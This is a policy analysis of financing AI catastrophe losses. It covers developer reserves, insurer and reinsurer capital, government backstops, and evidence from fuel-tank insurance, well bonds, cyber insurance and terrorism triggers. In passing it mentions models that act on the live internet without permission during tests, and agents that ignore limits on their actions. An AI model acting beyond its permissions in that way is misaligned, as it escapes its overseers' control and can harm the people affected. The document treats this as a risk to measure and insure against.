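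### Charging for the government's layer

Trout and colleagues reply that the government could charge developers for its promise and attach conditions, such as requiring them to be more open about their models. They also report that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, although this is weak evidence because no reactor accident has reached the government's layer.

The government could remove much of the subsidy by charging developers a fee for its layer. If a developer had a 1% annual chance of causing the $50 billion loss, a fee matching the expected loss in the government's $29.5 billion layer would be $295 million a year. Precautions that halved the risk would cut the fee by $147.5 million. With the $20 million saved through the pool, the developer would save $167.5 million in total, enough to justify spending $100 million on the precautions.

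The nuclear estimates show how hard it would be to set the fee. If two reasonable methods differed by a factor of 37, one might produce a fee of $295 million and the other $8 million, and developers would argue for the lower one.

This problem affects conditions less, because a government can require developers to protect their models from theft without knowing the exact chance of an accident. Trout and colleagues add that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Private evaluators could not run those tests.

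The government would also need a believable penalty for a developer that broke the conditions. If the government withdrew its promise to pay, the victims would suffer for the developer's mistake. It would do better to pay them anyway and remove the cap on the developer's liability. The law that limited BP's liability for the Gulf oil spill has such a rule, but Price-Anderson does not, so a careless reactor owner gets the same cap as a careful one.

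## How large a loss each party could pay

A layered scheme works only if each payer can cover the losses in its layer. Insurers and governments have far more money than AI developers do. But most of insurers' money already backs other obligations, and an AI catastrophe would reduce the value of some of it.

### The money in insurance

American property and casualty insurers, which cover cars, homes and businesses, had $1.30 trillion of capital in mid-2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. PC Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026). Reinsurers worldwide had a record $800 billion, according to an Aon estimate reported in Jimenez-Sanchez's *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (2026). The reinsurance figure depends on which companies the estimate includes. For the end of 2025, Aon counted $785 billion and another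 broker, Gallagher Re, counted $648 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Reinsurers face pricing pressure after capital climbs to $648 billion*.

Both brokers' totals include money from outside investors, such as catastrophe bonds. Artemis, which tracks these bonds, put the amount outstanding at $67.6 billion in late November 2026. The test losses compare with each source of money like this:

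| | $2 billion loss | $50 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of US property and casualty insurers | 0.2% | 4% | 77% |
| Global reinsurance capital | 0.3% | 6% | 125% |
| Catastrophe bonds outstanding | 3% | 74% | 15 times the total |

Insurers have survived losses close to $50 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost them $41.1 billion in 2005 (Claims Journal, 2011), and the same storm would cost them around $100 billion today (Florida Realtors, 2025). The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 cost them $40 billion. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) estimates a 10% chance that natural disasters will cost insurers about $320 billion in a single year.

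The insurance industry could afford the $50 billion AI loss if enough companies shared it, but they have not agreed to pay it. A $1 trillion loss would be much harder to cover. Insurance Business' *10 worst natural disasters in the US based on insured losses* puts the combined cost of those ten disasters at $442.7 billion, adjusted for inflation. That is less than half of $1 trillion, and insurers had decades to pay it.

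### Why one danger gets a small share

The $1.30 trillion is divided among many companies, and insurers do not use their capital to pay each other's claims. Each company's capital also has to back every policy it has sold. If an insurer spent half its capital on AI claims, it might still have enough for a normal year of car crashes and house fires, but not for a bad one. Rating agencies would downgrade it, and many business customers would leave because their lenders require a highly rated insurer.

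Reinsurers limit their exposure even to the dangers they know best. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* estimated that hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and fires together would cost 20 large reinsurers 21% of their capital in the worst year in 250. Insurers have modeled those dangers for decades. They would risk much less on AI, because they have little idea how likely an AI catastrophe is.

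If reinsurers committed 2% of their $800 billion in capital to AI catastrophes, they could pay $16 billion, less than a third of the $50 billion loss. The 2% is an illustration, but it would be a large commitment to a new danger.

Most existing catastrophe bonds would not pay for an AI catastrophe, because each covers only the disasters named in its contract, usually hurricanes or earthquakes. Some cover cyberattacks and might pay if an AI system caused one. Selling $20 billion of AI bonds would take almost as much money as investors put into all the catastrophe bonds issued in 2026 by late November, which Artemis counted at $22 billion. The average bond in the first half of the year was $285 million, according to Aon's *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026), so developers would need to sell about 70 of that size.

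### What Washington has spent

The federal government spent about $120 billion after Hurricane Katrina, roughly three times what insurers paid. Congress approved about $100 billion of disaster aid in December 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, and about $4.6 trillion through six pandemic relief laws. The federal government has therefore committed well over $50 billion several times, and over $1 trillion at least once.

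The US federal government keeps some disaster money ready, but an AI incident might not qualify for it. The law governing its main relief fund defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. The president declared the COVID-19 pandemic a major disaster in every state, so a released pathogen would probably qualify. A software error that stopped billing at 10,000 businesses probably would not, and those businesses would have to wait for Congress to approve aid.

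### Each payer against each loss

In the table below, "ready" means the payer has cash, or government bonds it can sell within days. An amount in a cell is the most that the payer could pay toward the loss.

| Payer | Exists now? | $2 billion | $50 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with about $211 billion after its share sale | Yes | Ready | Ready, until it spends the money on computing; then needs borrowing | Out of reach |
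| A start-up with $100 million | Yes | $0.1 billion ready | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| A university lab with an open-weight model | Yes | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| A developer's insurers, with a $300 million limit | Yes | $0.3 billion ready | $0.3 billion ready | $0.3 billion ready |
| Reinsurers that commit $16 billion to AI | No | Ready | $16 billion ready | $16 billion ready |
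| Investors in $20 billion of AI catastrophe bonds | No | Ready | $20 billion ready | $20 billion ready |
| A $20 billion pool of five developers | No | Needs asset sales or borrowing | $20 billion, from asset sales or borrowing | $20 billion, from asset sales or borrowing |
| A full public fund of $50 billion, held outside the budget | No | Ready | Ready | $50 billion ready; more needs borrowing |
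| The US government | Yes | Needs borrowing | Needs borrowing | Needs borrowing |

Of the existing payers, only a rich developer or the government could cover the $50 billion loss. If a start-up or a university lab caused it, only the government could cover the loss.

Some open-weight developers are wealthy. Meta, which has published the weights of several models, had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025 and could easily pay for the $2 billion loss. A developer's wealth, and whether a court can reach it, matter more than how the developer releases its models.

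### When the reserve falls with the disaster

The table assumes that each payer's money keeps its value, but a disaster can reduce a company's wealth just as the claims arrive. BP's shares lost more than half their value in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and the rating agency Fitch cut BP's credit rating by six steps in one day.

An AI developer could find it equally hard to raise money after an accident. A developer valued at $1 trillion could raise $50 billion by selling new shares amounting to about 5% of the company. If an accident cut its value to $100 billion, it would have to sell a third of the company to raise the same amount. Investors might not buy any shares if they thought it might owe much more than $50 billion. Banks might also refuse to lend, because loan agreements often let them do so after a serious setback.

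A reserve can have the same weakness if the developer invests it badly. Suppose a developer keeps $50 billion in a trust, half in short-term government bonds and half in AI shares. Its model then causes the $50 billion test loss, and AI shares fall 70% that day:

- the bonds are still worth $25 billion;
- the shares are worth $7.5 billion;
- the trust has $32.5 billion, so the victims can collect 65 cents on the dollar.

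In general, if a reserve of R has a fraction s in AI shares and they fall by a fraction d, what remains is:

R × (1 − s × d)

To have $50 billion left after the fall, the developer would have needed to start with $50 billion ÷ 0.65, or about $77 billion.

A 70% fall in a day would be extreme. The Nasdaq index, which is mostly technology shares, fell 78% after the dot-com boom, but over two and a half years. In a slower fall, the trust could keep more of its money by selling early, if its managers realized in time how far prices would drop.

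A reserve for AI accidents should hold no AI shares, and certainly none in the developer that set it up. A finance director might still prefer shares to bonds because, if the shares returned 9% a year and the bonds 4%, the shares would earn an extra $1.25 billion in the first year. But even if the trust kept all its returns, it would have to hold the shares for about 26 years before they could fall 70% and still be worth more than the same money in bonds.

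Insurers and pension funds cannot easily avoid AI shares. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, since the launch of ChatGPT, the leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A pension fund that tracks the index owns shares in all of these companies. If AI shares crashed, even an insurer that had never covered an AI risk could lose money on its investments.

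Reinsurers went through a milder version of this in 2022, when rising interest rates pushed down the prices of both bonds and shares. According to Aon, their capital, excluding money from outside investors, fell from $579 billion to $482 billion that year, mostly because of investment losses. Reinsurers then raised prices and offered less cover.

Insurers keep much of their money in bonds, so an AI crash might hurt them less than 2022 did, unless it also made many companies default on their debts. S&P estimates that 20 reinsurers would have a $73 billion buffer in a severe stress before losses depleted their capital, but this assumes that their investments earn normal returns, so it doesn't show how large the buffer would be in an AI crash.

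### Could the government still borrow?

A financial crash usually makes it easier for the US government to borrow, because frightened investors sell shares and buy its bonds. This is the main reason a government is better able to pay for a very large loss than anyone else.

The exception was March 2020, when investors who needed cash sold government bonds too. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of the bonds in about five weeks to steady the market. It could probably do this again after an AI disaster, although buying so many bonds is riskier when inflation is high.

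An AI crash would also reduce tax revenue. US federal revenue fell by 12% between 2000 and 2003, partly because the dot-com crash wiped out taxable profits on shares and partly because Congress cut taxes. The economy may depend more on AI now than it did on dot-com companies then. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that spending on AI added more than one percentage point to American economic growth in 2025.

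The government also has less room to borrow than it did before earlier crises. Federal debt held by investors rose from about 35% of the country's yearly output in 2007 to 79% in 2019, and is now about 100%, or roughly $30 trillion. Borrowing $1 trillion more at 4% would cost $40 billion a year, less than 1% of federal revenue. But if investors lost confidence and demanded one percentage point more interest on the whole debt, the extra cost would eventually reach $300 billion a year.

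The United States could therefore almost certainly borrow enough to cover the $50 billion loss, and very probably the $1 trillion one. It is much less certain that it could borrow $5 trillion or $10 trillion after a crash that had also damaged its economy. Poorer countries would reach their borrowing limits sooner. Zambia stopped paying its foreign bondholders in November 2020, during the pandemic. If a pathogen crossed borders, many governments would need to borrow at once.

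### Losses beyond anyone's means

Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused health losses of more than $10 trillion in the United States, in 2026 dollars. The pandemic relief laws mostly supported workers, businesses, hospitals and local governments. Families of the dead could claim up to $9,000 from the federal government for a funeral. The September 11 fund paid an average of about $2.1 million per death. At that rate, compensation for about 1.2 million COVID-19 deaths would have cost $2.5 trillion.

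If an AI disaster cost far more than anyone could pay, reserves would make little difference to most of the victims, and only something done beforehand could. Suppose a planned model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 trillion disaster, nearly a year of the world's output. Suppose also that all the payers together could find $1 trillion:

1. The average loss is $10 billion a year.
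2. If the disaster happens, victims receive 1% of what they have lost.
3. The other 99% is an average of $9.9 billion a year that no reserve or later lawsuit can make anyone pay.
4. A government can make the developer take this cost into account only before the disaster, by charging it $9.9 billion a year or by restricting what it may build or release.

The argument is also a reply to the objection that Trout's indemnity program would spend developers' fees instead of saving them. Saved fees would help victims of a $50 billion disaster but make almost no difference after a $100 trillion one. The government might do more good by spending the money on preventing such a disaster.

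The choice between charges and restrictions depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a limit is safer than a charge when a little too much of an activity could do enormous harm. If a charge is too low, the developer pays it and builds the dangerous model anyway. An enforceable ban prevents this, but if the model was safe, everyone loses its benefits.

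The main difficulty, as with any fee based on risk, is that nobody knows whether the probability of a disaster is really 1 in 10,000. A government could justify almost any charge or ban by imagining a large enough disaster. It would do better to base restrictions on test results, such as whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen.

Reserves that cover only smaller losses would still have some value. Better security in a developer's test environment might prevent both a $2 billion accident and a far worse one, so a developer that feared paying for the smaller accident would also reduce the risk of the larger one. A $50 billion reserve could also buy food and medicine after a $1 trillion disaster.

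### What the amounts mean for each holder

These figures support relying on developers, at least the rich ones, for the $2 billion loss. Anthropic can pay that much without help, and $2 billion of government bonds in a trust would remain available if its shares collapsed. The case is much weaker for the $50 billion loss, because developers' wealth depends largely on future business that the accident could destroy.

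Insurers seem more able to pay a $50 billion loss than their current policies suggest, because the industry has the money. But many companies would each have to agree to risk a small share of their capital, which will take years if it happens at all. Catastrophe bonds would bring in new money backed by safe collateral, but probably only a small amount. A public fund could cover the whole $50 billion once it was full.

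Only governments could pay the $1 trillion loss, so people who oppose a government backstop can object to its terms but can't replace it with a private payer.

Better data could settle some of the disagreement. Developers could publish how much cash they would have after their fixed commitments, and whether their banks could refuse to lend after an accident. Regulators could ask insurers how much they would owe if one widely used model failed. American insurers' annual filings already list the shares and bonds they own, so regulators could also estimate how an AI market crash would affect their capital. Trout and colleagues want British and American authorities to commission models of AI catastrophes, which could combine insurers' claims with their investment losses.

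The hardest figure to estimate is how likely a very large disaster is compared with a moderately large one. If a $50 billion loss has a 1% chance each year, a $1 trillion loss with a 1 in 2,000 chance each year has the same average annual cost. Private money could cover most of the expected damage if the true chance of the larger loss is much lower than that, but if it is much higher, most of the expected damage will fall on governments or the victims, however large the private reserves are.

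## Whether the party that holds the money prevents accidents

A reserve is more useful if it also makes disasters rarer. Supporters of developers, insurers and public funds each claim that their choice does this. No AI catastrophe has happened yet to test these claims, so the best evidence comes from industries that have many accidents.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks, such as gas stations, to have at least $1 million of coverage for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds, financed mostly by fuel taxes, to help owners comply. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or rusting.

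By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

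Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. One insurer's yearly premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. With private insurance, but not with the public funds, an owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner. That was more than the extra cost of paying for the work a year earlier, which was roughly $2,700.

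| State | Who paid for leaks after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurers | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | Public fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | Public fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal law required better tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

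About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the other half came from stations that closed. Stations closed at about the same rate in both states, but the ones that closed in Michigan had leaked more often.

The Michigan result is good evidence that insurers can prevent accidents. Every tank owner in the state lost access to the public fund at once, so careful owners choosing private insurance can't explain the result. Owners might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but they risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank.

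The size of the effect is less certain. Michigan began with more leaks and older tanks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. By that comparison, private insurance reduced leaks by 14% of the original rate instead of 23%. Michigan was also the only state that switched during the study, so something else that happened there could explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the study in nine states that later closed their own funds.

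The Michigan study is also more informative about prices than about who holds the money. A public fund could charge more for old tanks, just as the FDIC charges risky banks more for deposit insurance. But public funds may find it harder to be strict. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that state funds seldom refused to pay owners who had broken the technical rules. Legislators saw the payments as an entitlement, and refusing to pay would have left the pollution in the ground. A public AI fund would have the same problem with a careless developer.

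### Bonds for Texas oil drillers

When an oil or gas well in Texas stops producing, its owner has to plug it so that it does not pollute groundwater. Small drillers could avoid this cost by going bankrupt, so a 2001 law required every driller to post a bond to show that someone would pay for the damage it left behind. The bond was usually $25,000 for up to ten wells and $250,000 for a hundred or more. Companies selling the bonds looked at a driller's finances and safety record when they set the price.

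Drillers had to comply when they renewed their annual licenses, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower (2019) used this timing in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* to study the bonds' effects.

Many of the smallest drillers left the industry. According to Boomhower's online appendix, 28.3% of the smallest fifth of firms left in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure hardly changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. Most of the small drillers' production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Pollution and accidents also fell:

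- Firms leaving the industry had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month. This fell to about three.
- Violations of the rules protecting water fell by about a quarter.
- Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69% for each active drilling rig.

The fall in blowouts is the result most relevant to AI, because blowouts are rarer and more serious than ordinary violations. It is also the least certain, because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual drillers and had to compare blowouts across the whole state before and after the law. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduced the estimated fall to 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 97%.

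Large drillers' violations of the water rules did not change much, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). A similar bond requirement for AI would probably affect a start-up with $100 million far more than Anthropic, which can already pay for a $2 billion accident. But a $1 trillion disaster would exceed even the richest developer's assets, as a serious accident can exceed a small driller's, and nobody would sell the developer a bond that large.

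Companies can also avoid cleanup costs by selling their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied hundreds of thousands of wells in four states in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. An NBER summary of their work, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged within five years if they had changed hands. Wells that ended up with small firms did especially badly. Part of the difference may come from owners selling their worst wells. An AI developer could similarly transfer a risky model to a company with few assets, so a rule on reserves would need to require the new owner to hold enough money too.

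The Texas study supports making companies prove that they can pay. It does not show whether an insurer, a public fund or the company itself should hold the money, because it compared having a bond with having none.

### Why cyber insurance did less for security

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use the history of cyber insurance to argue that liability may not be the best way to make AI safer. An insurer can tell a lot about a fuel tank from its age and material, but predicting which companies hackers will break into is much harder.

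For years, cyber insurers relied mostly on questionnaires. An insurer that asked for a proper inspection could lose the customer to a competitor that asked for less. Insurers also learned little from the claims they paid. A 2023 study co-written by Daniel Woods, based on more than 60 interviews, found that lawyers often controlled the investigation after a breach. They discouraged written reports because people suing the company might obtain them, so insurers could pay a claim without learning which safeguard had failed.

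Insurers can make money without this information by charging thousands of customers an average price, limiting what each policy pays, and raising prices after a bad year. These practices don't make a customer's computers more secure.

Losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, did make insurers stricter around 2021. Many began to refuse cover to companies that did not require a second proof of identity when employees logged in. This suggests that cyber insurers can improve security after losing enough money. The evidence that they failed comes from interviews, which cannot measure how many break-ins there would have been without insurance, so it is less direct than the evidence that Michigan's insurers succeeded.

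AI developers are more like cyber insurance customers than gas stations, because people trying to misuse an AI model would adapt to new safeguards as hackers do, while rust doesn't adapt to a better tank. The models also change every few months. Trout and colleagues would try to avoid the cyber insurers' information problem by making a structured investigation report a condition of settling any major AI claim. Developers might resist if courts could order them to give the reports to victims' lawyers.

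### Anesthesia and car insurance

Trout and colleagues put more weight on anesthesia, where they report that deaths fell by about 90% after insurers and doctors began pooling their claims. But hospitals also bought better monitors in the 1980s, including pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national monitoring standards in 1986, and drugs and training improved too.

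The effect of the claims project is hard to separate from the effects of these changes, partly because even the effect of the monitors is hard to measure. A Danish trial in the early 1990s randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter. It found no significant difference in deaths or overall complications, but deaths were too rare for the trial to rule out a benefit.

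The size of the fall is also in dispute. Robert Lagasse's 2002 review found that about 1 in 13,000 patients died from anesthesia-related causes at the hospitals he studied, while Trout and colleagues give 1 in 100,000 for the 1990s. Researchers count these deaths in different ways. The claims project probably saved lives, but the 90% fall does not show how many.

Insurers' effect on road deaths is also hard to separate from other causes. American road deaths fell from more than 5 per 100 million vehicle miles in the mid-1960s to about 1.3 in 2023. The insurers' crash-testing institute says drivers of cars with its best rating in one frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its worst. But seat belts, safer roads, laws against drunk driving and federal safety standards also helped. Insurers deserve some credit for the standards too, because State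 Farm and other insurers sued after the government dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Supreme Court sided with them in 1983.

However, insurance may have made drivers less careful. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many introduced compulsory car insurance or no-fault laws. They found that wider insurance led to more road deaths. No-fault laws, which limit what careless drivers owe, increased deaths by about 6%.

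So crash tests may have saved lives even though insurance policies may have led to some deaths. A government could pay for the equivalent of crash tests for AI with a levy on developers, without anyone insuring the developers' losses.

### When insurance would make a developer more careful

In the 2025 paper on AI developers, Trout first considers why an uninsured company might take too much or too little care. A developer may have little to lose, expect a government rescue, or rush a release to beat its rivals. Its executives may also be overconfident or care too much about this year's profits.

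Fear of bankruptcy can make a developer either less careful or more careful. A start-up that will run out of money in six months unless it releases a model has little reason to spend four months testing it. A profitable developer may be very careful, because an accident could destroy decades of future profits.

Suppose again that spending $100 million a year on precautions would halve a 1% annual chance of a $50 billion loss. An accident would bankrupt an uninsured developer, while full insurance would let it carry on as before. The yearly amounts that three developers would expect to save by taking the precautions are:

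| Developer | No insurance | Insurance at a fixed price | Insurance priced by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has $10 billion to lose | $50 million | $0 | $250 million |
| Has $400 billion to lose and estimates the risk correctly | $2 billion | $0 | $250 million |
| Has $400 billion to lose but thinks the annual risk is 0.01% | $20 million | $0 | $250 million |

Insurance priced by risk would persuade the first and third developers to take the precautions. Without insurance, the second would already take them and would spend up to $2 billion a year if necessary. Insurance priced by risk would reduce that limit to $250 million, so it could make this developer less careful. Fixed-price insurance would give none of them a reason to spend the $100 million on precautions.

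The case for insuring the richest developers therefore depends heavily on whether they underestimate the danger. Trout thinks they do, partly because the industry is young. That is plausible, but the true risk is unknown, and nobody has measured how far developers' private estimates are from it.

Insurance could also help with managers' short horizons. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a chief executive who expects to stay for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before it happens. In that case, spending $100 million on precautions would only reduce profits during those years. If the developer had insurance priced by risk, the same precautions would cut its premiums by $250 million a year, starting while the chief executive was still there.

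These incentives depend on the developer being liable for the damage. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause. In the faulty-update case, contracts limit what the developer owes to about $1 billion. A 1% chance of owing that would add $10 million a year to its premium, so halving the risk would save it only $5 million a year.

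### Who can see the risk

An insurer also has to know whether the developer has taken the precautions. Using the tests that Trout and colleagues propose, it could charge more to insure a model that acted on the live internet without permission in 8% of test runs than one that did so in 1%.

But the insurer still would not know how much more to charge. A model that breaks the rules eight times as often might be eight times as likely to cause a $50 billion accident, or only slightly more likely. If the insurer underestimated the difference, it might offer a $5 million discount for precautions that cost $100 million, and the developer would turn the discount down.

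Some evidence suggests that insurers are not yet examining their customers' AI risk closely. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the results may not conflict. Still, these are businesses that use AI, and insurers should find them easier to judge than companies building new models.

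Bond investors would probably know less about a developer's safety than an insurer would, because they would rely on someone else's safety score. A government agency could learn the most if the law let it inspect developers and demand records, but it would need staff who could understand what they found.

*Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, a paper about fuel tanks, argues that insurance can work where regulation fails because agencies do not have the resources to monitor every firm. This argument is strong for tens of thousands of gas stations but much weaker for five frontier developers, since an agency could afford to have staff at each one.

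Michigan, too, relied on both insurers and inspectors. State officials inspected between 30% and 40% of tanks each year, and federal law required owners to buy insurance and report leaks. The study therefore measured the effect of risk-based prices in an industry that the government already regulated.

### From leaks to catastrophes

Michigan had roughly 1,700 leaks a year in the early 1990s, so researchers could detect a 20% fall fairly quickly. If five AI developers each had an independent 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about one every 20 years on average. If insurers halved each developer's risk, the chance of having no catastrophe in 20 years would rise from 37% to 61%, so 20 years without one would be only weak evidence that the insurers had helped.

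This also makes it harder for competition to drive out bad insurers. Charging too little to cover rusty tanks would soon lose an insurer money, but an insurer that underpriced AI catastrophes might report profits for decades, win customers from stricter competitors, and then fail when a large claim arrived.

Small accidents provide more useful evidence about large ones when both have the same causes. Rust can cause both small and large fuel leaks, and poor containment of AI agents could lead to both small and large accidents. But teaching a chatbot not to invent refund policies would not help prevent someone from using a model to make a pathogen.

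The studies of tanks and drillers therefore give good reason to expect that prices and bonds can change what companies do. They are a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect on AI catastrophes, because a measure that reduces leaks by 20% may not reduce engineered pandemics by the same proportion.

### What AI insurance contracts could reveal

Researchers could start with prices. Regulators could ask insurers what they would charge the same developer with and without a safeguard, such as a better-isolated test environment. If the price did not change, the insurance would lack the link between price and safeguards that seems to have worked in Michigan. If the safeguard lowered the price by less than it cost, the developer would still have little reason to adopt it.

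They could then check whether developers had delayed releases or fixed their test environments because an insurer required it. Such changes would be a good sign, especially if the insurer had refused to cover a company that would not comply. Cyber insurance shows why a completed questionnaire would not be enough.

New insurance policies for businesses that use AI could provide an experiment similar to the one in Texas. If an insurer began testing customers' AI systems at renewal, it would test some businesses in January and others in December, for reasons unrelated to AI. If incidents fell first among the businesses that renewed in January, the tests would probably be the reason.

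When insurers exclude AI from their policies, customers lose that cover at renewal, so researchers could also compare these businesses' accident rates before and after the change. A fall in accidents would suggest that insurance had made the businesses careless. Researchers would need to count accidents from a source other than claims, since businesses can't claim for accidents that aren't covered.

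There are too few frontier developers for this kind of study. Independent evaluators could instead test the developers' models regularly and record how often agents ignored limits on their actions, before and after an insurer began charging more for such violations. An improvement only at the insured developers would be some evidence that the charge worked, but with five companies, a change of management at one could produce the same result.

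## Whether the money would reach the victims

A reserve can be large enough and still leave victims unpaid. Suppose a faulty model gives thousands of clinics slightly wrong drug doses, and several hundred patients die. Before a patient's family can collect from the developer, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices that AI played a part. Each clinic sees one or two deaths among people who were already ill, so the pattern may appear only when someone compares clinics.
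2. Investigators trace the error to a particular model and company. The clinic may have bought its software from a supplier that adapted another company's model and has since replaced it.
3. The family proves that the developer is liable, or an official finds that the event meets the trigger that releases the money.
4. If there isn't enough money for everyone, a court or trustee decides which claims come first.
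5. Someone works out what each family has lost and pays it.

If 80% of victims get through each of the first three steps, only about half reach the last two. A larger reserve would not help the rest. An incident database would help with the first step. CSIS proposes modeling one on the system American pilots use to report safety problems, so a clinic could report odd doses before anyone knew the cause.

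How much victims have to prove depends on who holds the money:

| Who holds the money | Must victims show AI's role? | Must they identify the developer? | Must they prove liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer or its liability insurer | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| The victim's own insurer | No | No | No |
| A no-fault public fund | Yes | No | No |
| A government that pays afterwards | Depends on the law it passes | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

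A victim's own insurance is the most direct source of compensation, but AI exclusions could block it. An insurer with such an exclusion can refuse a claim by showing that AI contributed to the loss, while the developer can refuse if the victim cannot show that its particular model contributed. A clinic, for example, could be refused by both. If the exclusion is worded as broadly as W. R. Berkley's, merely alleging that AI was at fault might give the clinic's insurer a reason not to pay.

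### Merck's claim after NotPetya

The drug maker Merck sought payment from its insurers for more than six years, even though it had insured its own property and so did not have to prove that anyone was liable. In June 2017, hackers used Ukrainian tax software to spread a destructive program called NotPetya. It infected 40,000 computers in Merck's network, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023). Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and notified the 26 insurers that shared its cover.

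Most of the insurers cited an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. The wording, which Masters (2022) reproduces, excluded losses from acts by a government, its armed forces or its agents, whatever else contributed to the loss. A consultant for the insurers had concluded that Russia was probably behind the attack.

A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck. The judge gave great weight to the exclusion's failure to mention cyberattacks, a danger both sides knew about, according to DAC Beachcroft's *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023). In May 2023 an appeals court also ruled for Merck, holding that the exclusion required military action, as Carrier Management (2023) reported. By then only eight insurers were still contesting the claim, and they settled in January 2024 on undisclosed terms, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

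Merck won in both courts because the insurers had relied on old wording. Lloyd's of London has since required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude certain attacks backed by governments. Whether such an exclusion applies depends partly on who carried out the attack, which can take a long time to establish. The American and British governments took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. A company with $1.4 billion at stake can afford to argue about this for years, but a clinic with a $5 million loss probably can't.

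### The Boston Marathon bombing

Official triggers can fail too. On April 15, 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. The Treasury never certified the bombing under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). More than a year later, a Treasury spokesperson would say only that the secretary "has not determined" that an act of terrorism had occurred, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

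The Treasury has never explained this publicly. Insured losses may have fallen short of the $5 million minimum, or officials may have doubted that the bombers' motive met the legal definition, as Claims Journal reported. Most insurers GAO interviewed said similar silence after another attack could leave them unsure whether to pay claims. If they guessed wrong, they might break state law or their own contracts.

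Certifying the bombing as an act of terrorism probably would not have released federal money, because losses also had to exceed $100 million that year. But it could have changed what businesses received from their insurers. Many policies exclude only certified acts of terrorism, so a shop that had declined terrorism cover could be better off if the Treasury did not certify the attack.

No certified event had ever triggered the program when Hemenway wrote on September 29, 2026. Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026) reports that the House's renewal bill would require the Treasury to publish a notice within 30 days of starting a review, and would let it announce that it was not reviewing an event. A regulation already requires this notice, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) report on the bill. The 30 days begin only when the Treasury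 starts a review, so it could still say nothing after an attack like the one in Boston. Risk managers have asked for a deadline for the decision itself.

### What an AI trigger would have to define

*Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, GAO, 2025) gives three reasons why even a very costly cyberattack might not qualify under TRIA: it might not be violent or dangerous, the attackers might want money rather than political influence, and the damage might occur abroad. An accident such as the faulty update would not qualify.

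A trigger for AI would therefore need its own definitions. One possible version is:

- **Kind of failure:** An AI model materially contributed to the harm, meaning that without it the harm would not have happened or would have been much smaller. This would include mistakes, agents acting without permission and criminal misuse, even if the developer had not released the model. It would exclude falls in share prices.
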